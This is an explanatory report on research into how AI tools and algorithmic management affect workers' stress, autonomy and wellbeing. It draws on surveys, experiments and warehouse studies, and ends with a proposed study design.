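Hours worked are also a poor measure of strain when AI changes the work itself. A programmer might once have spent 50 minutes of an hour writing code and ten reviewing a colleague's. If AI agents write the code, she may spend the whole hour reviewing. She then makes more decisions and has fewer stretches of routine work in which to recover.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the most intensive users delegated tasks, ran them in parallel and shifted their own effort to supervising and combining the results. OpenAI's staff used the agent for recruiting, sales and planning as well as programming. Willison, who often runs two or three projects at once, writes that he gets a great deal done but that his mental energy for the day is nearly gone "after just an hour or two".

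*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes two burdens of supervising AI tools. One is quality control, which means making sure the code works. The other is the mental effort of reading, filtering and refining suggestions, including discarded ones. An engineer who prompts a tool five times to get one usable answer tests only that answer but has to read and judge all five.

The main numbers on this strain come from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) gave the name “brain fry” to mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios, 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced it. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. One finance director went back and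 forth with an AI tool until they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

Rogelberg reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14 percent more mental effort than others, and had 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. People using up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity dropped sharply among those using four or more. Among workers with brain fry, 34 percent intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of the rest. ITPro reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 percent, and affected 18 percent of software developers and about 9 percent of managers and leaders.

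These figures need some caution because the survey asked whether people had *ever* had fatigue caused by AI. That wording suggested the cause to respondents, and a single bad afternoon would count. At most about 210 respondents said yes, so there are few in any one occupation. A single survey also can't establish whether AI use or exhaustion came first, since people with too much to do may start using a fourth AI tool because they are already exhausted. BCG also has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on how to organise work around AI. Bedard told Rogelberg that companies should respond by redesigning roles and training people to plan and prioritise.

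The survey also provides some support for optimism. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* says that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and leaves time for creative ones. Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman distinguish brain fry from burnout, which is chronic. The same tool could therefore reduce a worker's burnout over a year while leaving them more tired by late afternoon.

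This also helps explain why AI scribes seem to relieve doctors while coding agents exhaust some programmers. A scribe produces one draft at a time, about a conversation the doctor can remember. A coding agent may return hundreds of lines of code the programmer has never seen, while two other agents wait for instructions.

### Less meaning and less agency

Someone can have a manageable workload and still feel that the work is no longer theirs. In the job demands–resources model, this is a complaint that AI removes resources, regardless of how it affects demands.

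In experiments by Wu and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, people did one task with generative AI and then another without it. Gülen (2025), in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, reports more than 3,500 participants. They did better work with the AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task, during which they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes a major fall in people's desire to work unaided.

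The rise in people's sense of control matters as much as the drop in motivation, because it implies that they had felt less in charge with the AI's help. The boredom is harder to interpret. An ordinary task may seem dull only because the previous one was so easy. That would matter in jobs where people switch between AI-assisted and unassisted work all day, but much less in jobs where they use AI for nearly everything. After all, the professionals at Procter & Gamble felt more excited and energetic when they worked with AI.

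AI's effect on workers depends heavily on which tasks it takes over, and optimists assume it will take over the drudgery. To test that assumption, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 aspects of meaning, such as whether they had freedom in how to do a task, whether it made them happy, and whether they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy. The researchers then used a language model to produce ratings for 10,131 tasks across the economy, and compared computer-based tasks likely to be exposed to AI with those that were not.

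The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, which image models can now produce, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling students, depended more on personal contact and on noticing how other people feel. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, the results on happiness and freedom held up, but the result on creativity did not.

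The differences were mostly small, and the researchers counted gaps as slight as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They also measured exposure with patents, which show what inventors hope to automate, not what employers buy. The results cast doubt on the idea that AI tends to take over the boring parts of a job, but they don't establish that people are losing the parts they love. An art director, for example, may enjoy her work more if software produces ten rough layouts and she develops the best one.

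A writer's enjoyment probably depends on when in the process she uses AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people can become less satisfied and do worse work if they have only a passive role in the early creative stage. This may harm stronger writers most.

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, looked at what happens when an AI system takes the initiative. They showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting with a talking assistant called TAI, in reality a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated flowerpot. TAI gave either good or poor suggestions, and either waited until someone addressed it or kept joining in. Half the participants imagined themselves as the team's leader and half as members of the team. Those in the leader's place rated the leader's autonomy as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5:

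| | TAI waited to be asked | TAI spoke up unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Good suggestions | 3.71 | 2.44 |

Competence and initiative together cut autonomy ratings by more than a point, but either one alone made little difference. Ratings of meaning and satisfaction followed the same pattern. When the TAI had both, participants thought the leader had become redundant, or "TAI's assistant". People in the leader's place were most confident in their abilities, at 5.79 out of 7, when the TAI was competent but didn't take initiative.

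The proactive TAI's rudeness in interrupting does not seem to explain the result. It also interrupted with poor suggestions, and those did not harm the leader's autonomy, perhaps because he could overrule them. A bigger weakness is that the 50 participants were imagining a job from short videos. They may have overestimated how much they would mind, since people get used to capable colleagues who speak up. The result still suggests that better AI could make the loss of agency worse, because someone with no good reason to overrule an assistant has less left to decide.

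### Whether the strain fades with experience

Some of this may be temporary. People new to AI tools check too much, or the wrong things, and try more projects than they can finish. With practice they could learn which output to trust and when to stop. Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. The most intensive Codex users had also started to reuse established workflows, which should save them from working out every instruction from scratch.

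Other evidence suggests that experience won't be enough. According to Axios, early adopters and enthusiasts, often seen as high performers, were most at risk of brain fry, and these are hardly beginners. The tools also keep changing, and participants in the technostress study described having to keep learning new ones. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, excitement came first and strain built up later, whereas problems caused by inexperience should be worst at the start. In the public-sector survey, expectations had risen most in South Africa, where generative AI was most embedded in daily work, although South African offices differ from European ones in many other ways.

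None of these researchers followed the same workers for longer than eight months, so their studies don't show how people will feel after several years. Ranganathan and Ye don't expect the problem to go away on its own. They recommend an "AI practice", in which teams handle non-urgent AI output in batches, protect time for concentration and pause before major decisions. This could help with interruptions and constant switching between tasks, but it would do less for the analyst with 14 reports to write unless her manager also agreed to reduce the number to 12.

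## The case that the harm comes from AI used to manage workers

In warehouses and call centres, software often sets how many tasks workers must do, times the work and flags anyone who falls behind, whereas no manager told the employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study how many tasks to take on. Many trade unionists and labour researchers think this use of AI does the most damage. Software that directs, monitors and scores people can raise demands and reduce control at the same time, as in the call centre where the suggested script became compulsory. Workers with bad scores can also lose shifts, a bonus or their job.

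Much of the software used to manage workers contains no AI in today's sense. It can work with just a timer, a target and a rule for issuing warnings. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, distinguishes fixed rules, which are relatively easy to audit, from machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data and can adapt to workers' behaviour. Most studies don't separate the two, so their results apply to digital management in general and can't show whether AI makes it better or worse.

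### From badge scan to warning

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known example. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in online forums for Amazon warehouse workers and on interviews with 16 workers from 16 American warehouses. The researchers had no direct access to the warehouses and interviewed no managers, so they describe the system as workers experience it.

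A worker starts her shift by scanning her badge at a workstation or with a handheld scanner, and the system then records every scan under her name. She gives up some privacy by doing this, and may not know it. One man didn't know Amazon was counting his packages until managers told him his rate during his first week.

The system then assigns the work. A picker, who collects goods from shelves, gets a route on the scanner and must scan a container, a shelf location and an item before moving on to the next item. An experienced picker may know a quicker route but officially can't take it, so she has lost control over the order and method of her work.

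A worker loses control over the pace of her work when the system starts timing her. It measures the gap between her scans and records "time off task" after a few minutes without one. The gap looks the same in the data whether she was resting or waiting for a broken conveyor belt to restart.

The system uses the scans to calculate how many items she handles per hour and compares this rate with a target. Workers in the forums say the target is over 200 items an hour for newly hired pickers and 420 in peak season, which leaves less than nine seconds for each item. A screen at the workstation displays the current rate. According to one worker, breaks count against it. If so, a picker with a target of 200 who takes a 15-minute break in a four-hour stretch has to collect 800 items in three hours and 45 minutes, or about 213 an hour. A popcorn machine counts the same as a chocolate bar, so her score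 depends partly on which items the software sends her to fetch. This can weaken her sense of agency.

The last step is the warning, when a manager asks the worker to explain why her rate is too low or why she has too much time off task. The manager can accept the explanation and clear the record, or begin disciplinary action that may end in dismissal. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination". Several interviewees said that whether a manager believed their explanation depended partly on how well they got on with that manager.

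Supervisors assigned and timed work long before computers, but a supervisor with a stopwatch can time only a few people at once. At Amazon, the scans that workers make to do their jobs also measure how fast they work. Most of the automatic tracking didn't cover workers who did little scanning, such as those restocking stations.

### How workers win back some control

Workers use many "tricks", as they call them, to get around the system. A stower, who puts goods on shelves, may scan one book ten times and then shelve ten copies together, so he seems to work very fast. A picker can print the barcodes for shelves and items and scan them all in one place. Others log out when they get a long route, wait five minutes for the system to give it to someone else, and log back in for a better one. To take a longer break, a worker may ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for her before the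 system records time off task.

Cheon and Erickson see these tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. While working in a factory, Burawoy became absorbed in beating the quota even though he knew this mainly benefited his employer. Nobody forced him, and the extra pay did not explain his effort. The game made dull work more interesting and gave him a feeling of control. The Amazon workers' tricks similarly let them use their ingenuity and have a little say in how they work.

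But most of the tricks help workers meet management's target, and none lowers it. Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon would bother to stop them, since they largely serve its interest in high rates. Some tricks also shift the burden to colleagues, as when a picker leaves a bad route for someone else. Workers can also risk their jobs by using them. One interviewee had friends who lost theirs after managers caught them in the break room while they were clocked in. The study did not measure stress, but it suggests that workers can regain some sense of agency while their workload stays the same.

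### How many employers use such tools

The broadest figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The organisation, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked about 15 uses of software, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* sorts into three groups:

- Instruction tools allocate schedules, tasks or clients, or tell workers how to do a task.
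- Monitoring tools track things such as hours, speed, location, fatigue or the tone of calls and emails.
- Evaluation tools set targets, reward or punish performance, or rank workers on a leaderboard.

The table gives the percentage of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind.

| | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | about 90 | about 90 | about 90 |
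| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
| Japan | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 |

These totals overstate how many people are actually managed by software, because a firm counts as a user if it has just one tool, even one that only collects data about workers. The differences between countries are more informative. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, while European firms tended to have fewer and used evaluation tools much less. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), 55 percent of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Japan. Legal limits on monitoring may partly explain this gap.

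Nearly two-thirds of managers whose firms used the tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Some 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Managers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of systems their own firms chose, so these figures are a useful check on what unions report.

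Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out that these consultations mainly involved managers. So workers who are timed and scored by the software may have had no say, even in firms that reported consulting workers.

### What Nordic workers report

For *Computer in Command*, Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed 6,769 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They focused on warehouses and customer service because they expected heavy use of algorithmic management there. They asked about eight practices, including automatic scheduling, location tracking and leaderboards, and combined each person's answers into an index from 0 (certain that their workplace used none of the practices) to 1 (certain that it used all of them). They also scored six outcomes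 from 0 to 1, and adjusted the results for age, gender, pay, education, sector, country, workplace size and managerial role.

The first two columns of figures below show the predicted scores for workers under no algorithmic management and under the maximum level. The last two show the predicted change between those extremes for workers with the least and the most influence over company decisions and new computer systems.

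| Outcome | None | Maximum | Change with least influence | Change with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.35 | 0.58 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Workload | 0.39 | 0.56 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Job insecurity | 0.14 | 0.33 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.61 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Trust between staff and management | 0.76 | 0.55 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Satisfaction and motivation | 0.81 | 0.70 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

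Few workers were at either extreme of the index, and the average score was 0.38. A worker who scored a quarter of the scale higher would typically report stress about 0.06 higher. That difference is modest, but all the other outcomes showed similar ones. Many workers also blamed the software directly. Among those with at least five of the practices, 56 percent said the practices made them more stressed and 19 percent disagreed.

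Where workers had a lot of influence, algorithmic management was no longer associated with lower autonomy, trust or satisfaction. Openness from management also helped, but less. Among workers who strongly agreed that management always explained its decisions clearly, the drop in autonomy was 0.07 instead of 0.28, and the drop in trust was 0.09 instead of 0.19.

The links with stress, workload and job insecurity did not reliably weaken with more influence or openness. In the job demands–resources model's terms, having a say seems to protect resources without clearly reducing demands. A worker who helps choose the scheduling software may trust it more and still have too much to do. The estimated rise in stress was almost halved for workers with the most influence, but there were too few of them to tell whether this was a real benefit or chance.

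Jensen and colleagues conclude that influence and openness are not enough. In the publisher's summary, FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), Nørgaard warns that surveillance and control will harm the work environment beyond some level of intensity, and calls for regulation through law, collective agreements and company rules. The survey does not show where that level might be. The researchers fitted a straight line to the data, which assumes that each step up the index does the same harm as the one before.

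### Why the survey can't prove cause

All the answers come from one point in time, so the survey can't establish whether stress rose after the software arrived. A company under pressure to reduce costs might cut staff and install monitoring software in the same year. Its workers would then report more monitoring, more work and more fear for their jobs, even if the software caused neither the extra work nor the fear. Managers who already distrust their staff may also be the most likely to monitor them, so the mistrust could have come before the software. The researchers did not adjust for companies' finances or the quality of their managers.

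Workers' perceptions may also distort the index. Of the workers asked whether their employer monitored their computer activity, 73 percent were unsure or did not know. Someone who is stressed and distrusts management may be more likely to suspect surveillance, and that suspicion would count as exposure in the index.

The sample may also be biased, because only 15.3 percent of the union members invited took part, and people with a grievance about monitoring had more reason to reply. Weighting the answers by age and gender made little difference, but it can't correct for this self-selection. Think tanks close to the labour movement produced the study with help from unions. But unions cover much of the workforce in these countries, so their members are more typical of workers there than union members are in the United States.

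The results on influence have the same weakness. Employers who listen to their staff may also set gentler targets or use the same software mainly for planning. A trial that gives only some workers a new say, such as one with warehouse committees, is a better test of whether influence itself helps.

Jensen and colleagues also discuss a representative survey of German and Spanish workers, which found weaker and more mixed links. They suggest this was because few respondents had much exposure to algorithmic management. Only 7 percent of the Germans were subject to more than one form of it. Both surveys could be right if these practices do serious harm when employers use many of them together, but little when a company uses only a scheduling program.

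### Injuries and illness

Critics argue that tracked quotas cause injuries as well as stress. This is plausible, since a worker who lifts and twists hundreds of times an hour has less time to move carefully, and one who is behind on her quota may not stop when her back starts to hurt. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), an editorial in an occupational health journal, treats algorithmic management as an emerging health and safety problem.

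The evidence is stronger on pace than on injuries. Riso and colleagues cite warehouse studies that link strict picking and scanning rates to unsustainable work speeds. They also cite a review that links algorithmic management to greater occupational risks and poorer mental health among platform workers, especially those who deliver food and groceries. But delivery riders also face traffic, bad weather and low pay, so it is hard to tell how much of the risk comes from the app. Riso and colleagues say researchers have not yet established that algorithmic management causes these harms. A convincing test would compare injuries in similar warehouses before and after some of them changed their targets.

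There is better evidence that the purpose of monitoring matters for mental health. Riso and colleagues describe a 2002 survey of 347 customer-service agents in two British call centres, in which intense monitoring strongly predicted strain. Agents were less exhausted and depressed where managers used monitoring to develop staff rather than to punish them. This survey also covers a single point in time and long predates today's AI, but its findings are consistent with what call-centre workers told Partnership on AI about automated call assessments.

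### The case for algorithmic managers

Defenders of algorithmic management compare it with the human managers it assists or replaces, who may give friends the best shifts or judge someone by a single recent mistake. Software can apply the same rule to everyone, and Riso and colleagues cite Nordic research suggesting that it can allocate shifts and assess performance more consistently and with less favouritism. In logistics, it can also make sure that drivers take their mandatory breaks, and sensors can warn of hazards before anyone notices them. In some French emergency departments, systems that predicted patient surges helped spread the work and lowered staff stress.

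In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers using these tools said their decisions had improved, because they had more information, could decide faster and had more autonomy. But they were judging their own decisions, and a decision that is better for the firm may mean more work for its staff. The extra autonomy also went to managers, whereas Nordic workers under the most algorithmic management reported the least autonomy.

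Software does not necessarily remove favouritism either. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, but those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think it made no difference or increased bias. At Amazon, favouritism could return when managers decided whose explanations to believe and whose records to correct.

Efficiency is a stronger argument for some tools than for others. Riso and colleagues report that route-planning software at the delivery company UPS saved more than 1.5 million gallons of fuel within a year and let drivers make more deliveries in less time. But a 2022 analysis of 63 studies on monitoring employees found no improvement in performance on average, along with more stress and lower job satisfaction. An employer could therefore keep software that plans the work and drop much of the individual tracking without an obvious loss of output.

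### Experiments on who is in control

Experiments can separate the effect of algorithmic control from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, paired 244 "workers" with 244 "managers" online, nearly all of them students. In each 90-second round, the worker moved on-screen sliders to their midpoints, and both earned points for each correct one. Either the manager or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the group. A worker who missed it earned nothing for that round.

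Workers performed better when a human manager imposed the minimum, but afterwards they were less likely to trust that manager with any of their points in a game where the manager could keep them all. When an algorithm imposed it, performance did not improve and trust did not fall. People may resent control mainly when they see it as a sign that another person distrusts them.

This gives the defenders some support, but the experiment's conditions were very different from those in a warehouse. The algorithm chose at random, although participants did not know that, and the manager had no influence over it, whereas Amazon's workers know that management is responsible for their targets. In other experiments that Riso and colleagues describe, people thought promotions and layoffs were less fair when an algorithm made the decision. The type of work may explain the difference, since one of these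 experiments found that people object less to algorithmic decisions about mechanical tasks than about tasks that need human skills.

In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Kyung ran a field experiment to test whether leaving workers a choice helps. Kyung recruited food-delivery riders through a large riders' union in Asia and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had to take the orders an algorithm gave them, another chose from a list it recommended, and the third worked without it. Riders who could choose took longer over deliveries than those who could not, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported feeling more autonomous and more proficient than either of the other groups.

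They felt more autonomous than even the riders with no algorithm, which suggests that good recommendations can add to people's control as long as they are free to turn them down. A warehouse picker on an hourly wage would gain less from choosing her next item than a rider would from choosing an order, because a better order pays the rider more. The slower deliveries help explain why a company that competes on speed might prefer to choose the orders itself.

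## Does AI lower workers' wellbeing overall?

National surveys have so far shown no large fall in workers' average wellbeing linked to AI, although some show small declines. Doctors with AI scribes mostly report relief and warehouse workers often report pressure, but neither group is typical of the workforce, so researchers need national surveys to measure the overall effect. Most of the survey data come from before generative AI became common at work, so they can't rule out harm from the tools people use now.

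### German workers from 2000 to 2020

The longest record comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used it to compare workers in occupations with more and less exposure to AI between 2000 and 2020. They found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health and their satisfaction with it improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

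The economists used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in those years. This method compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In the invented example below, accounts clerks have high exposure to AI and gardeners have little, and both rate their job satisfaction from 0 to 10.

| Invented figures | 2014 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
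| Accounts clerks | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| Gardeners | 6.6 | 6.7 | +0.1 |

The estimated effect of AI is the clerks' change minus the gardeners' change:

−0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 points

The clerks can start out happier than the gardeners, but the method is valid only if the clerks' satisfaction would also have risen by 0.1 without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups' satisfaction moved in parallel before AI arrived. They use an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year. If the clerks' satisfaction was already falling relative to the gardeners' in 2005, something other than AI was probably responsible.

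Giuntella and colleagues found no such divergence before AI became widely available, which makes their comparison more credible. But another change could have affected office and manual workers differently at about the same time as AI. The pandemic is an obvious possibility, since it began in 2020, the last year of the data.

### Why an earlier draft reported harm

The same economists had reached a more negative conclusion in a 2023 draft, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*. They reported in the abstract that since 2015, as German firms adopted more AI, workers exposed to it had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs, and more worried about job security and money.

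For the draft, the economists measured exposure with the panel's 2020 survey, which asked people how often they worked with digital systems that process speech, images, text or other information. Respondents didn't need to know whether these systems counted as AI. The economists calculated what share of workers in each occupation used them at least weekly, and classed occupations above the median as exposed. They then assigned each worker the exposure of their first recorded occupation, and included only people who had started work before 2000, so that the rise of AI could not have influenced their choice of occupation. The remaining sample was older, averaging 46, so the results can't be extended to young workers.

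After 2015, the life satisfaction of workers exposed to AI fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to other workers', and their job satisfaction fell by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Even if it were two points on the panel's scale from 0 to 10, these declines would be at most a tenth of a point. Exposed workers were also 14 percent more likely to be very concerned about job security, but the economists found no significant effect on mental health, anxiety or diagnosed depression.

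The draft and the published article use the same survey, years and basic method, so the difference probably comes from choices in the analysis, most likely the measure of exposure. Moving a few large occupations from one group to the other could easily erase such a small effect. The two versions are also closer than their abstracts suggest, because a fall of 0.04 standard deviations is small and neither version found damage to mental health. The mental health finding deserves more confidence than the results on satisfaction, which changed between versions.

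Neither version covers the spread of generative AI, because the data end two years before ChatGPT's release. The draft cites a survey in which only 10 percent of German firms used any AI in 2021. By August 2026, 44 percent of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The German results therefore mostly concern older systems that far fewer people used.

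### Worse health among British users of newer technology

In a British survey of nearly 5,000 workers, people who worked with AI software, wearable trackers or robots had worse health and wellbeing, while those who used laptops, smartphones and instant messaging had better, according to Outsource Accelerator. Soffia, Skordis and colleagues conducted the survey for the research programme that led to the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025). They suggested that newer technologies might make jobs less secure, more intense and less meaningful, and leave workers with less autonomy.

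They measured wellbeing with the EQ-5D-3L, a standard health questionnaire on which people report no, some or severe problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Only the anxiety or depression item is close to what burnout questionnaires measure. A call-centre agent could be exhausted every evening and still report no problems on the other four.

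The questionnaire is better at detecting the effects of physical work, and workers in physical jobs are also the most likely to encounter robots and wearable trackers. Laptop users more often have office jobs, and may be healthier for reasons unrelated to laptops. Statistical adjustments can reduce such differences but rarely remove them. The survey is therefore good evidence that people who work with newer technology are less healthy, but weak evidence that AI is the cause.

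### Surveys that ask who uses AI

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) has some of the best data on actual use of AI at work. It uses a 2023 Statistics Finland survey of 5,742 employees, 71 percent of those invited. Employees were asked whether their workplace used AI, including chatbots, machine translation and speech recognition, and whether they worked with it themselves. About 9 percent worked with AI themselves, and another 19 percent said their workplace used it but they did not.

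AI users were no more or less satisfied with their jobs than other employees, but they were more engaged, meaning they were more likely to agree with statements such as "I am enthusiastic about my work". The link was strongest among those for whom AI was essential to the job. The job demands–resources model would predict this if AI mainly added resources, but enthusiastic people may also be quicker to take up new tools. Neither measure captures exhaustion, so the survey can't show whether AI users were more tired.

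The Finnish survey's result on job satisfaction counts against large effects, but it is compatible with the small declines in the German draft. With 585 users and about 5,100 non-users, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, three times the fall in life satisfaction in that draft.

Bryson and colleagues suggest that high trust and a strong safety net protect Finnish workers from some of the disruption. That is plausible, but a study of one country can't test it. In Britain, Zhou, Leiva-Granados and colleagues found that employee-centred personnel policies increased the benefits of established technologies but did not reliably offset the harms of newer ones. A company's policies are a much weaker protection than a welfare state, so the Finnish explanation and the British finding could both be right. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026)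 caution in their brief on the Finnish results, *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association*, that the pattern may change as more people use AI.

The most positive results come from an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries in early 2022. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Nakavachara (2025) analysed the answers of those whose companies had adopted AI. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved mental health at work, 21 points more likely to say it had made work more enjoyable, and 9 points more likely to say it had improved physical health and safety.

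These gaps are hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Users judged how AI had affected them, but non-users judged how it had affected workers in their company. Nakavachara also grouped "worsened", "no effect" and "don't know" together and compared them with "improved". Non-users may well have said "don't know" more often, since they were guessing about other people. That alone could make users look better off, even if AI had helped no one.

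*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* is a broader study of more than 8,000 employees in the 27 European Union countries. Those with more exposure to AI systems, automated tracking and software that allocates work had slightly lower life satisfaction and felt slightly less financially secure. The data did not support the researchers' expected explanation that AI reduces wellbeing by causing strain.

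Better data should follow. The OECD repeated its survey in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers in 13 countries, and included more industries. The first results, published on 1 December in *The employment impact of AI*, cover employment, hiring and job security rather than wellbeing.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use exposure as a substitute for use. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, point out that exposure measures ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone adopts AI. This can make effects on users look much smaller than they are. Suppose that an AI tool lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and that 30 percent of people in exposed occupations use it, compared with 10 percent in other occupations. The average gap between the two groups of occupations would then be:

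0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.04 standard deviations

These figures are invented, but the result matches the fall in life satisfaction in the German draft. A small average effect across occupations could therefore hide considerable harm or benefit to the people who use AI.

Studies using similar data can find opposite results. Jiang and colleagues used patents to measure exposure to AI and found slightly lower job satisfaction in the Glassdoor reviews of more exposed workers. Chen, Huang, Song and Tan also combined patents and descriptions of occupational tasks with Glassdoor reviews, but they found a generally positive link between exposure and job satisfaction, according to Bryson and colleagues.

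Many surveys also don't distinguish AI assistants from software that manages people. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that three in five AI users in the 2022 survey enjoyed their work more because of AI. But among workers who reported AI-related data collection, 62 percent in finance and 56 percent in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform. A study that combines the two kinds of AI may find almost no effect, or an effect that depends on which kind is more common in its sample. The European study included both, which may be one reason its results were less favourable than those from surveys of AI users.

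Asking workers "Do you use AI?" can also miss those affected by their managers' use of it. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Green showed that managers' use of AI affects the quality of their subordinates' jobs. A warehouse worker whose shifts and targets come from an algorithm may truthfully answer that she doesn't use AI, and researchers will put her in the comparison group. If the algorithm has made her job worse, AI users will look better off by comparison. The Nordic survey avoided this problem by asking about specific management practices.

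An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects on different people. In Nakavachara's analysis, people born between 1981 and 1996 reported the strongest gains, while those born later reported greater enjoyment but no clear gain in mental or physical health. In the German draft, the declines in satisfaction were mainly among workers with a medium level of education. Several studies that Bryson and colleagues review find that satisfaction is higher with moderate AI use or exposure than with very little or a great deal. If that is right, AI could raise average satisfaction in a country where most people use it occasionally and lower it in one where many use it all day.

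Healthier and happier people may also be the first to use AI, which would make its effect on wellbeing look better than it is. In Nakavachara's sample, 78 percent of men used AI, compared with 66 percent of women, and men were more satisfied with their jobs. Workers satisfied with their jobs were about 19 percentage points more likely than others to credit AI with better mental health. The gap between AI users and non-users was smaller, at 11 points after Nakavachara adjusted for job satisfaction. General contentment may therefore explain many of the favourable answers.

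Bryson and colleagues adjusted their results for health, occupation and education, and in further checks for past employment and earnings, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain. The German economists followed the same people over time, so they could remove the effects of any personal differences that stayed constant, including unmeasured ones.

### Fear of job loss

Many studies also mix up how AI changes people's work with how it makes them feel about the future. A review for the British programme, *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?*, treats the risk of automation, workers' expectations of it and the actual adoption of technology as three separate influences on satisfaction. In a briefing on job quality, Soffia, Skordis and colleagues found that the job insecurity that came with new technologies cancelled out many of their potential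 benefits. AI could therefore make someone's job easier and still leave them feeling worse.

The distinction may also partly explain why, in the German draft, workers exposed to AI became more worried about their jobs and less satisfied, while their mental health did not change. If fear of replacement caused the fall in satisfaction, better-designed tools would do little to reverse it, and credible job guarantees or retraining might do more.

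Such fears don't depend only on actual job losses. A worldwide survey by the payroll company ADP found widespread job insecurity despite three years of historically low unemployment (Fortune, 2026). The OECD's December brief reports that workers' concerns remain substantial, although few firms say AI has played a major role in job cuts and most don't expect it to in the near future.

In Finland, however, fear of being replaced by technology did not rise between 2018 and 2023, and people who had this fear were no more likely than others to later change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs. The 2018 survey was face to face and the 2023 survey was online, which may have affected how readily people admitted this fear. Even if the fear turns out to be unfounded, it can still harm a worker's wellbeing for several years.

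### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would start with employers who already plan to introduce AI. Researchers would stagger the roll-out in random order, as in the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, but across several hundred offices, hospital wards or warehouses. That trial lasted only 24 weeks, but some workplaces would have to wait two or three years for AI so that researchers could measure lasting exhaustion. Randomising whole workplaces would also be better than randomising individuals, because a manager who sees AI users working faster may raise the whole team's targets.

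The researchers would need to record how much each person used the AI and whether it also monitored or scored them. Ideally, they would randomise the scoring too, giving some workplaces only an assistant and others the same assistant with performance scores. This would test directly whether the harm comes from the tool or from its use in management.

Workers would answer questions about exhaustion, satisfaction, autonomy and sense of agency before AI was introduced and every six months afterwards, with separate questions about fear of losing their jobs. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit or lost their jobs. Otherwise, average wellbeing could appear to rise only because the unhappiest workers had left.

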